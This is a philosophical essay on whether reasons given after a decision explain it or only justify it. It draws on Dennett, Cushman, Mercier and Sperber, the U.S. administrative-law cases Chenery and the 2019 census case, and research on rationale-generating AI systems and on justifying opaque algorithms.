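Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, based his theory of belief and desire on prediction. He described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we would calculate what every part of the machine does under the laws of physics. From the design stance, we would assume that the program works as designed. From the intentional stance, we would treat the computer as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe about the board and what it wants, and expect it to choose a good move. In practice, its opponents take the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it.

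In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered the objection that, on this view, beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. He argued that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description gets some items wrong. His example was rows of black bars with random specks scattered over them. The bars are real, even though a description that mentions only bars gets the specks wrong. In an earlier essay, he imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics. He argued that they would still miss something if they failed to see that many quite different movements would have placed the same order.

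It makes no difference to the truth of such a description when somebody first gives it. Suppose the manager read the man's application in a minute between two meetings and put it on the "no" pile. The next day she can't recall deliberating at all, but says that he had never managed a budget. Her colleague looks up ten earlier applications for similar posts:

| Managed a budget? | Asked for a high salary? | Interviewed | Rejected |
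|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 |

The rule that she interviews people who have managed a budget matches nine of the ten decisions. The rule that she rejects people who ask for a high salary matches five, no better than tossing a coin. For a thousand decisions in the same proportions, a plain list of verdicts takes 1,000 bits, one for each applicant. Someone who already has the applications could use the budget rule and an efficient code for its exceptions, which takes about 470 bits plus a little for the rule, while the salary rule saves nothing. By Dennett's standard the budget pattern is real, and the manager's answer can be true even though she remembers no reasoning and may have put the answer together on the spot.

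The ten cases support a claim about how she generally chooses, but they are weaker evidence about why she rejected this particular man on Monday. He had no budget experience, so he would fit the pattern even if his creased shirt had put her off. A defender of the view can reply that she would have rejected him in a pressed shirt too. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't tell a listener what happened on Monday.

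### When both reasons fit

In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts describes Davidson's challenge as a demand that explanations by reasons be capable of being true and not be mere rationalisations. Either of the manager's two points, the budgets or the salary, makes sense of a single rejection. Across the ten cases, the two points don't always favour the same decision, so looking at more of a person's conduct often answers the challenge.

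Sometimes the record doesn't show which reason the manager acted on. For example, every applicant without budget experience might, by chance, also have asked for a high salary. Sehon then asks what the manager would have done in cases that never came up. If she would have interviewed an experienced applicant who wanted a high salary, the salary was not her reason. This claim about what she would have done can be true even if no such person applied.

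The reply begins to fail if either point alone was enough for her to reject the man. Changing one fact about him would then have made no difference to her decision, even if the salary made her throw the application aside. A defender can look for finer differences in her conduct. Perhaps, if someone had told her right then that the salary was a misprint, she would have picked the application up again, then rejected it a minute later over the budgets. But we can also suppose that she would have done and said the same things in every case, whichever reason she acted on, so that the test could not identify that reason.

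Dennett would accept that result. He held that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person with no deeper fact to show which of them was right. This is believable for some decisions. When someone turns down a job with low pay and a long commute, there may be no answer to which of the two decided it. It is less believable if one thought caused the manager's hand to move and the other had no effect, since that would be a fact about Monday even if nothing else she did or would have done revealed it. Anscombe could say that the manager's own understanding determines which reason was hers, but that raises the problem of Adrian again.

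A causal theorist will also ask what makes the counterfactual claims true, and will answer that the manager would have acted differently because a different desire or belief would have caused her action. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, which discusses a similar account by the philosopher George Wilson, points out that Davidson would probably treat "in order to" as an early stage of the causal theory, then analyse it in terms of causes. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, makes a different objection to Sehon, arguing that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal, though not in the sense used in physical science. The more a teleologist relies on what the agent would have done, the closer the view comes to the causal theory it was supposed to replace. The teleological view keeps its advantage when we want to understand how someone generally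 decides and don't need to know which event caused a particular decision.

### A program that puts a frog's reasons into words

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) at the Georgia Institute of Technology describe a system they built to give reasons for a machine's behaviour without reporting how the machine decided. They used the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then a river on floating logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and collected 225 moves, each paired with a spoken reason. From these they wrote a set of rules, called a grammar, that produced a suitable sentence for any move in any situation. They then trained a neural network to translate a description of the board and the move into such a sentence, much as a program translates French into English.

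On three maps, the network's sentences matched the grammar's rule for the situation in 78, 69 and 80 per cent of test cases. Always choosing the most common rule would have matched at most 20 per cent. These figures show that the network learned what people would say in different situations, but they do not measure whether its sentences matched the reasons of any game-playing program.

Fifty-three people then watched videos of three robots that had to fetch food in a version of the game. All three made the same moves, but one gave the network's reasons, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons. One participant said it had felt "like a friend rather than a robot", and others thought they could see into its mind.

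In a later, larger project, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected spoken reasons for over 2,000 moves from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it, and players could correct the transcripts. This time the network learned directly from the players' words. One version received only the seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog as input, and the other received the whole board.

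In the first study, 128 people rated three reasons for each of five moves: a player's explanation that the researchers had judged the best, one from the network, and a random one from the collection. Four questions covered their confidence in the agent, whether the reason seemed human, whether it justified the move, and whether it helped them understand the move. The network's reasons scored better than the random ones on all four questions, and the players' best explanations scored higher still.

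A second study asked 65 other people to compare the two versions of the network:

| Which version people preferred | Nearby cells only | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| For confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| After a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| After an unexpected move | 18 | 45 |

People liked the reasons based on the whole board because they seemed to show planning. But the researchers had found that a program could learn to play well using only a limited window around the frog. A reason that mentioned a distant log could impress people even if such a program never took the log into account. The moves in these studies also came from human players, so participants who said that a sentence helped them understand the agent were reading text a network had generated about a person's move.

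Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent", and that they gave up an accurate view of that process for speed. They preferred "rationale" to "rationalization", partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses. They argue that people, too, sometimes explain themselves without access to how they decided, and that we still learn something from what they say.

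Dennett's theory gives this defence some support. A program might choose each move by looking up a number in a table and still behave like something that wants to reach the other side and avoid cars. It would then be true to say that the program wants these things, whatever the table contained. But the pattern has to be in the program's own behaviour, and the network learned its patterns from human players. Frogger was chosen for the 2017 paper partly because learning programs do not learn to play it as people do. This is a reason to doubt that a human explanation fits the program's behaviour beyond the move in question.

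This doubt can be tested. One of the network's sentences explains a move to the right as a way to be more central and have more time to react to cars from either side. If that is the program's reason, it should usually move left when it starts too far to the right, and it should be less likely to move towards the centre when there are no cars. Neither project tested this. One participant preferred the detailed reasons because knowing the agent's plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier", but that would be true only if the agent then acted as those reasons implied.

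## The view that a rationalisation can become true by being adopted

The Frogger network generated explanations for moves but had no influence on them, whereas a person who gives a reason for a decision can later act on that reason. Suppose the creased shirt did put the manager off on Monday, and she never thought about budgets. On Tuesday her colleague asks why she turned the man down, and she says that he had never managed a budget. She finds her answer convincing, and when the next pile of applications arrives she looks for budget experience first. She now does turn people down for lack of budget experience, although that was not why she rejected the man on Monday.

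Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people often change in this way and are usually better off for it. The journal that published his article printed 26 commentaries with it, many of them critical, and a reply in which he conceded some points.

### Cushman's useful fiction

On Cushman's account, when we reason about what to do, we use our beliefs to predict what each action would lead to, then pick the action whose results we most want. But much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms instead. An infant who crawls to a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. Someone who comes home flips the light switch out of habit. People follow norms by copying those around them, without always knowing what a practice is for. Natural selection shaped the instincts, past rewards shaped the habits, and generations of other people shaped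 the norms, so all three tend to produce sensible behaviour even when the person has not worked out why it is sensible.

Rationalisation is reasoning backwards from an action to beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. An infant who instinctively pulls back from an edge, for example, then adopts the belief that heights are dangerous. The belief did not cause the infant to pull back, but it is true, and the child can use it later in situations that the instinct does not cover.

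Cushman's example of a norm is a Fijian taboo on certain seafood for pregnant and nursing women. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially dangerous to infants. A mother who obeys only because others do will not eat the fish herself, but if she concludes that they are dangerous, she can also decide not to give them to her baby or a sick relative. In a commentary, Dahl and Waltzer object that most of the mothers in the original study already believed the foods were risky. The mothers might have reached that belief by rationalising their obedience, as Cushman proposes, but the interviews don't show that they did.

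Habits are harder to fit into the theory, because a person should have learned the relevant facts from the same experience that trained the habit. Cushman answers that people forget the facts and keep the habit, much as we remember that we liked a restaurant but not what we ate there. In another commentary, Berthelette and Kalbach argue that when a habit works properly, the belief and desire behind it were there all along, so the person's account of them is not a fiction. Cushman replies that some habits record only how well an action worked out in the past, and contain no beliefs about why.

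Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction". The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people infer their own attitudes by watching what they do, as an observer would. In Bem's theory only the person's picture of her attitudes changes, whereas in Cushman's the attitudes themselves change. Cushman thinks that when people ask themselves "why did I do that?", they often answer a different question without realising it, namely what facts would have made the action worth doing. So he does not claim that the infant's new belief explains why it pulled back, or that budgets explain Monday's rejection, and Davidson could agree with him about that.

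### The inference as Bayes' rule

Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite, or that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible. To rule out the crossbows, Cushman says, the person has to consider how likely each belief was to begin with, as well as how well it would account for the action. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two:

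P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

Here a is the action, b stands for beliefs and d for desires, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the first term is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would act that way, and the second is the probability of those beliefs and desires before the action is taken into account. Psychologists use the same formula to model how we infer what other people think and want, an approach they call inverse planning. Computer scientists use a version of it in programs that infer a person's goals from her actions.

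Suppose a walker comes to a path and turns back out of habit, without knowing why. Beforehand, she would have put the probability that the path is dangerous at 0.20. She reckons that she would turn back with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.3 if it were not, since she also turns back when she is tired or it looks like rain. So

P(dangerous | turned back) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

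Her estimate has more than doubled, and she can use it to warn a friend or to keep her dog on a lead. But the path is still more likely to be safe than not, so the calculation justifies some caution without justifying an outright belief that the path is dangerous. Cushman allows that the mental process may be much cruder than the formula it approximates, so people may believe their rationalisations more firmly than they should.

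The calculation helps her only if her habit makes her turn back more often from dangerous paths than from safe ones. Suppose she acquired it as a child, when a fierce dog lived beside a path like this one, and she now turns back from 42 per cent of such paths, dangerous or not. The two kinds of habit compare as follows over 1,000 paths.

| | Habit tracks danger | Habit left over from the dog |
|---|---|---|
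| Turns back from dangerous paths (200 in all) | 180 | 84 |
| Turns back from safe paths (800 in all) | 240 | 336 |
| Share of abandoned paths that are dangerous | 43% | 20% |

With the left-over habit, turning back is no evidence of danger, and her estimate should stay at 0.20. If she assumes she must have had a good reason and uses 0.9 and 0.3 as before, she still arrives at 0.43. She can't tell from turning back which kind of habit she has. Even with a good habit, she can go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. If she turns back from the same path on the next two days and treats each occasion as fresh evidence, her estimate rises to 0.69 and then to 0.87, though she has learned nothing more about the path.

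Cushman's case therefore depends on how often instincts, habits and norms suit the situations people now face. Weinberg and Weinberg, in *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions*, doubt that these suit rare decisions with poor feedback, such as choosing an education or saving for retirement. They imagine a worker who saves little because he is unknowingly copying older colleagues, and who then finds reasons for saving little. His colleagues have a more generous pension plan, and he would be more likely to notice this difference if he knew he was copying them. Hiring looks similar, since a manager seldom finds out how the people she rejected would have done.

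Cushman replies that people may be able to adjust how much they trust habit and reasoning as circumstances change. He also expects people not to learn from an obviously mistaken reaction, so someone who jumps at a rubber snake will not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. But this protects people only when they can tell that their reaction was mistaken, which the walker with the left-over habit cannot do.

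### Reputation and self-image

In *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, Altay and Mercier argue instead that people invent reasons to look good to others. They point to experiments in which people felt less need to justify an action if nobody else knew about it. In another experiment, having to give reasons for a choice made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise between the options, and participants in the United States less likely to. Altay and Mercier take this to mean that participants looked for the choice their own society would find easiest to accept. If participants had been trying to learn about the options, it is hard to see why the effect would have been opposite in the two countries.

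Their theory also explains why people stick to the reasons they invent. By giving a reason, a speaker tells her listeners that she shares their values and will keep acting on them, and she will lose their trust if she stops. Altay and Mercier add that other animals also have instincts and habits, so if rationalisation were simply a way to learn from these, we should expect to find it in other species. Cushman had cited evidence that other primates also come to value what they have chosen, but a monkey that likes a food more after choosing it has not produced a reason.

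In *Heroes of our own story*, Ullman accepts most of Cushman's account but asks why the inference so often favours the person making it. If I fail to study for a test, I blame the dull material, but if you do the same, I conclude that you don't like hard work, though we may both just have been tired. A method designed to extract accurate information should not explain the same behaviour differently depending on whose it is, so something must be biasing it in our favour, and Cushman would also have to explain why that bias is useful.

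The tilt can do harm. Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe Dana, whose newsagent gives her $20 in change instead of $1. She keeps the money, telling herself that he shouldn't be selling newspapers if he can't count, and that he sold her a damp one last week. The rationalisation comes before the act and permits it. If a friend talked her out of the point about the damp newspaper, she would look for another, because it was never the basis of her decision. Tierney and Uhlmann cite a study of hiring in which people who rationalised their decisions discriminated more by gender and thought themselves more objective.

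In his reply, Cushman agrees that there are two sorts of rationalisation and uses Ullman's names for them. "Self-serving" rationalisation makes us look better, to ourselves or others, and generally makes our reasoning worse. "Self-benefitting" rationalisation passes useful information to later reasoning. He suggests that one mental process may do both. He gives little weight to examples of bad people rationalising bad acts, since a knife makes a fight worse but is still useful in a kitchen, and he asks whether people who rationalise acts of charity become more charitable.

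This makes the theory easier to defend but harder to test. Stafford's commentary is called *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, and Cushman concedes that the standard laboratory effects, in which people come to prefer what they believe they have chosen, are usually small. He answers that experimenters typically trick people into arbitrary choices they can learn nothing from, so a sensible person should hardly change her mind. That defence is reasonable, but it also means these experiments provide little support for the self-benefitting kind of rationalisation.

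He finds better support in work that De Neys describes. Researchers asked people to answer puzzles at once, then let them think it over. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. Many of those who got it right (five cents) did so immediately, but could not say why the answer was correct until they had thought about it. This shows that people can construct a sound justification for an intuition after the fact, but it doesn't show that adopting the justification improves their later decisions.

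### Living up to the story

Several philosophers have held, independently of Cushman, that what we say about our own minds helps to shape them. In *The rationale of rationalization*, a commentary on Cushman's article, Veit, Dennett and colleagues suggested that the beliefs a rationalisation produces are sentences that we commit ourselves to treating as true, and then use to regulate what else we say and do. The manager's behaviour may already have followed a rough pattern before she said anything, but she can hold herself to that pattern once she has put it into words.

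*The Self as Narrator* (Velleman, 2006) builds a theory of the self on a similar idea. A robot that narrates its own day might announce that it is going to the supply closet for batteries. Part of its program inclines it to go, and another part inclines it to save energy. If the memory of the announcement makes the difference, the robot goes partly because it said it would. Velleman thinks people work like this, because we want our conduct to make sense to us, and doing what we said we would do is one way to achieve that. Someone who declares in the morning that she is now more of a runner than a pub-goer has given herself a reason to go running that evening.

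Velleman admits that the idea of people making themselves in this way sounds like a rabbit pulling itself out of a hat. It is less mysterious if a person's story first has to suit who she already is. Someone who hates running, for example, can't become a runner just by saying she is one. Once a person has a story that suits her, she adjusts her conduct to fit it.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), distinguishes reporting an attitude from avowing it. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally look at the sky, not into your own mind, and your answer is an avowal because you give it by making up your mind about the weather. A patient in psychoanalysis may accept, on good evidence, that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her, but if she doesn't think the parent did anything to deserve the anger, she can only report it, not avow it. When the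 manager says that a person with no budget experience shouldn't get the job, she is taking a position, and will have to defend it or give it up if her colleague disagrees.

Victoria McGeer argues in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that talk about beliefs and desires is partly a set of standards that we teach one another to meet. In her view, what people say about their own minds carries special weight because they, unlike observers, can make it true by living up to it. If the manager hires someone next week who has no experience with budgets, her colleague is entitled to ask why. Levy, another of Cushman's commentators, adds that people who keep to their stated reasons are easier to predict, and so easier to work with.

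Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin apply this to confabulation in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015). Researchers usually assume that a confabulator has misread her earlier state of mind. Strijbos and de Bruin think that when people attribute attitudes to themselves, they are also regulating their future behaviour. They therefore think we should ask both whether the manager described Monday correctly and whether she goes on to act as she has described herself.

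People can therefore benefit from accounts that are sincere but ill-grounded. Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, identifies two benefits. First, giving reasons helps people work out which reasons are good, because offering a reason for one act means endorsing it for similar acts. A man who says he bought a book so that he could write in it is treating that as a good reason for buying books, whereas most people wouldn't treat "because it's purple" as one. Second, the reasons connect separate choices into a pattern that means something to the person. Lisa Bortolotti, in *Stranger than Fiction* (2018), argues that confabulating also helps people see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. But she warns that one ill-grounded explanation often leads to other ill-grounded beliefs.

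Some of these benefits don't require a false account of the past. The manager could say, "I don't know what put me off him, but we do need someone who can run a budget." That would commit her to the same standard and leave her free to wonder whether the shirt had influenced her. Bortolotti replies that people who confabulate usually can't say this, because they are unaware of what influenced them and so don't know there is anything to admit. This excuses the manager on Tuesday, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who has learned how often people are wrong about what influenced them.

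### Monday's decision and the next one

A commitment that the manager makes on Tuesday cannot have caused what she did on Monday. So if the colleague is asking about Monday, a reason the manager adopted afterwards cannot answer the question, even if she sticks to it.

Velleman's theory avoids this difficulty only because, in his central cases, the story comes first. The robot announces that it will fetch the batteries and then goes. *living as storytelling* (2006), a blog post on his work, says that if we understand our behaviour only in retrospect, we have found out something about our life story and have not created it. Someone trying to find out what happened can get it wrong. The same limit applies to Moran's avowals. The manager can settle on Tuesday what she now thinks about budgets, but not what she was thinking the day before.

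Later events can change what we can truly say about earlier ones, as a defender of this view might point out. The philosopher Arthur Danto noted that nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years War had begun. In the same way, Monday's rejection might turn out to be the first step towards a department in which everyone can run a budget. But knowing where the decision led doesn't explain why she made it, just as knowing how long the war lasted doesn't explain why the fighting started.

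Veit and colleagues suggest another way out, which is for Cushman to accept that something like a belief was already at work before the person put it into words. Perhaps the manager had always been wary of applicants without budget experience, and Tuesday's answer made this explicit. The answer may well then be true of Monday, but because of how she was already disposed to choose, as on Dennett's own theory of real patterns, and not because she adopted it.

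Summers describes someone who stops eating meat because his best friend has stopped. When people ask him about it, he cites ethical concerns, and over the years he comes to find them convincing, until he really is avoiding meat for those reasons. His friend is still the reason he stopped, but ethics is now the reason he doesn't eat meat, and he would carry on even if his friend started eating it again. "Why are you a vegetarian?" can mean either "Why did you stop?" or "Why don't you eat meat now?", and he may honestly answer one question when the listener meant the other.

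Repeating a reason is not enough to show that someone has adopted it. If the manager has adopted hers, she should now interview a man in a creased shirt who has run budgets, and turn down a neatly dressed one who hasn't. If she still rejects men in creased shirts and finds something missing from each one's experience, she has only acquired a habit of talking about budgets. Suppose she has adopted the reason, and the man she rejected on Monday applies again in the spring, in a pressed shirt. She will turn him down because he has never managed a budget, which was not why she rejected him on Monday.

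## The view that reasons given afterwards justify rather than explain

When the man asks why the firm has turned him down a second time, he wants to know whether it has treated him fairly, and he will argue if he thinks it hasn't. He may not care how the manager actually reached her decision. On the fourth view, people who ask for reasons usually want this kind of justification. The manager gives a reason that favours her decision, and the man can accept or dispute it. Whether that reason led her to the decision is a separate and often less important question.

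This view holds that people produce reasons mainly to defend themselves and persuade others. It also holds that we ought to ask people to justify their decisions rather than explain them. The first claim, which is psychological, could be true even if we should still want to know why someone made a decision.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

Altay and Mercier's claim that people invent reasons to look good to others is related to Mercier and Sperber's broader theory that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly because it helped them argue with one another. *Why do humans reason?* proposed this theory in 2011.

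They define reasoning more narrowly than thinking, as the activity of finding and judging reasons for a conclusion. People reach most of their conclusions by unconscious inference, where they are aware of the conclusion but not of the process, as when someone glances at a stranger and takes him to be aggressive. The steps of an argument need not match the steps by which anyone reached its conclusion. So the manager can reach "not him" in one way on Monday and give her colleague a different argument for it on Tuesday, without any fault in her reasoning.

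Mercier and Sperber think this ability solved a problem in communication. Listeners benefit from what others tell them, but speakers can be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners don't take everything on trust. A speaker can still convince them if she starts from something they already accept and shows that it supports her conclusion. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier gives the example of Martin, who tells Sarah to take subway line B when she is planning to take line A. She may well ignore him, but if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans.

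The theory predicts that people will be poor critics of their own reasons. Listing the points against her own view doesn't help a speaker persuade anyone, so she should look mostly for points in her favour. She should also settle for weak ones, because a listener could raise many different objections, and waiting for his takes less effort than preparing for them all. The listener benefits from accepting good arguments but is harmed by accepting bad ones, so he should be harder to satisfy than the speaker, but willing to change his mind.

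Mercier and Sperber support this with results from a well-known puzzle. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to say which cards they must turn over to test a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". If the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10 per cent of people get such puzzles right alone, but about 80 per cent did in experiments where they discussed the puzzle in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only once someone had convinced them that they were wrong, rather than simply deferring to the cleverest person.

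Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They gave 237 participants five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another person's answer and argument. In one problem, the researchers had secretly switched the two, so that the argument attributed to the other person was the participant's own. When the researchers later described the trick, 53 per cent said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56 per cent had rejected their own argument. The rate was 66 per cent for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41 per cent for those supporting right ones, so these participants were not just dismissing whatever a stranger said.

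The people who noticed the switch tended to have solved the problem correctly, and Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the others may not have been paying much attention. Inattention doesn't easily explain why they were more critical of the bad arguments. But after the switch, people who had first answered wrongly saw the right answer presented as their own, and some may have recognised it as right without studying the argument.

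Even if the theory is correct, a reason that the manager gives to persuade her colleague may also be the true reason for her decision. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often construct arguments for conclusions they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he thinks it has since come to support reflective thinking and important decisions. If the manager weighed the man's lack of budget experience before she decided, that reasoning contributed to her decision, and she can report it afterwards.

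Knowing that a reason is good also doesn't help a listener tell whether it was the actual reason. The manager's colleague may be a good judge of whether inexperience with budgets is a reason to reject someone for this job, but the argument is equally good whether or not she rejected the candidate for that reason.

### The judge's hunch

Judges have to defend their decisions in writing, and Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, said openly that in difficult cases he worked out his defence after deciding. In his 1929 article "The Judgment Intuitive", he described studying the material, thinking it over, and waiting for a hunch about which side should win. He then looked through the legal rules and categories for those that would justify the result to himself and his critics. He thought good judges worked this way.

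On Davidson's view, an opinion written like this explains the decision only if the reasons it cites had already helped produce the hunch. They may have, because a judge who has spent a week reading about a contract may have a feeling about the case that depends on the contract's terms, even if he can't yet say how.

Others reply to Hutcheson that it doesn't matter where a decision came from if the opinion withstands criticism. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in 1961 that how a judge arrives at a decision is a separate question from how he justifies it, just as a scientist may get a theory from a dream and still have to test it. Having to justify a decision can also change it, since a judge who can't write a respectable opinion supporting his hunch may have to give it up.

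*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes how American appeal courts largely work on this basis. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but she reviews the reasons in his opinion and does not ask what really moved him. (Babic and colleagues allow an exception if there is evidence that he took a bribe.) If Mercier and Sperber are right, it makes sense for one judge to write the reasons and another to check them, because the author of an opinion is the person least likely to see what is wrong with it.

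But review can only test what is in the opinion. In a hard case, a competent judge might be able to write a sound opinion for either side, in which case the soundness of the one he wrote doesn't show why that side won. Appeal judges also normally defer to the trial judge on whether a witness was believable. A trial judge could decide a case because a witness's accent made him distrust the testimony, and never mention it.

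### Why a court may refuse a good reason

American courts are stricter with government agencies. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000 while the Commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The shares would have a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganisation. The Commission found no fraud, but it made the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while other shareholders could convert theirs into shares in the new company. The Commission said it was applying principles courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

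The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then defended its order on other grounds. It said long experience had shown that a strict rule was appropriate because managers have so much control over the timing of a reorganisation. The Court agreed that the Commission could have acted on those grounds, but found that it had not, and held that its action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

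Justice Hugo Black objected that the Court was only requiring the Commission to "use more words". Later events partly support him. The Commission reconsidered the case, gave new reasons and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent.

The Court does not apply this rule to lower courts. It upholds a correct judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because an appeal court can supply the right legal ground itself and sending the case back would waste time. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Agencies are treated differently because of who has the authority to decide. Congress had left it to the Commission to judge what investors needed. If the order depended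 on a judgement the Commission had never made, then nobody with the power to make it had done so, however good the lawyers' argument. A court that upheld the order anyway would be making the Commission's policy for it.

An agency can therefore rely on new reasons only by making a new decision. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), a case about DACA, a programme that protected from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended the programme in 2017 on the ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision in a memorandum that added policy reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision for those reasons, but she chose not to, so the Court allowed her only to elaborate on the original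 ones. It dismissed most of what she wrote as "post hoc rationalization". Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed and, according to LexisNexis (2020), thought the memorandum amplified Duke's explanation rather than replacing it.

The Court's phrase covers more than rationalisation in the critical sense. Duke might have had all of Nielsen's reasons in mind in 2017, and Nielsen's memorandum would then have been accurate about why Duke acted. The Court would still have refused any reason that did not elaborate on those Duke had given. Under the *Chenery* rule, courts compare what an agency says later with what it said when it acted, without examining whether the earlier statement was sincere. This gives people who challenge a decision a fixed set of reasons to answer.

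In one case, the Court did ask about sincerity. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) summarises the evidence against this account. Ross had taken steps to restore the question a week after he took office, with no concern for the Act, and his staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on voting rights as the reason.

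According to Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the reason Ross gave because it was contrived, even though it was "reasonable and reasonably explained". Only Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with both conclusions. Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) lists four justices as joining him in finding the decision reasonable and the other four as joining him in sending it back.

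LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) reprints a passage in which Roberts accepted that agencies often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. He did not demand a complete account of Ross's motives, but he objected that the only reason Ross stated seemed to be invented. Davidson would make a similar distinction between an incomplete account of someone's reasons and an invented one.

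WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports that Justice Samuel Alito thought judges should not ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". His worry is understandable, because officials rarely act from a single motive and judges could use an inquiry into motives to block policies they dislike. Roberts answered, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that the law requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them, and that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose". Opponents of the census question could have spent months showing that it would not help to enforce the Voting Rights Act. If Ross had never depended on that reason, refuting it would have given him no cause to change his mind, and he could have looked for another. The government eventually dropped the question from the 2020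 census.

### Justifying a machine's decision

Babic and colleagues want people to judge machines roughly as an appeal judge reviews a trial judge's opinion. They hold that an explanation should give a motivating reason, and that methods such as LIME are supposed to give one but don't. Because LIME's weights change from one applicant to the next, they regard the weights as a rationalisation of a single output. The weights don't justify the output either, because a method that only imitates a program doesn't reliably pick out what is morally relevant.

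A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can work these out afterwards without knowing how the program reached its output. They have to ask whether they can defend the resulting benefits and harms, or the procedure that distributed them. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and justifiable. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. Babic and colleagues also think that people, not another program, should do the justifying, and that a right to a justification matters more to those affected than a right to an explanation.

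Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, whom a program has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, the hospital would compare him with the other patients on need, the chance that a transplant would succeed, and the years of good health it could be expected to give. In an extreme version, the program has put 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 healthier black patients in their twenties. Tom is black and is 57th. This order would be hard to defend, unless perhaps it came from a lottery, which they think would normally be the wrong way to allocate kidneys. So asking the hospital to justify its decisions can reveal that a program is bad even if nobody knows how it works.

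Their argument is less convincing as a reason to give up on explanation. They contrast motivating reasons with normative ones, which leaves out explanatory reasons. A program may have no motives, but if it would have ranked Tom twenty places higher had his file listed him as white, then his race helps to explain his rank. We can find this out without LIME or a complete account of the program's arithmetic.

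One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. They imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly, except that it makes a fair result less likely for patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a program doesn't always make people trust it. But people lose trust in this program because they have learned what it takes into account. If they had looked only at the queue, they might never have noticed the problem, because most patients would have seemed to be in the right place.

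### A fair decision on paper

Discrimination is a harder test for the view. Perhaps the manager rejected the man because he was over fifty, but she says it was because he has never managed a budget, which is true and a good reason not to hire him. If her reasons only have to justify the decision, he has nothing to complain about. But the law forbids employers to act on certain grounds, so a court has to ask why she actually rejected him. Lawyers use the term "pretext" for a respectable reason that conceals a forbidden one.

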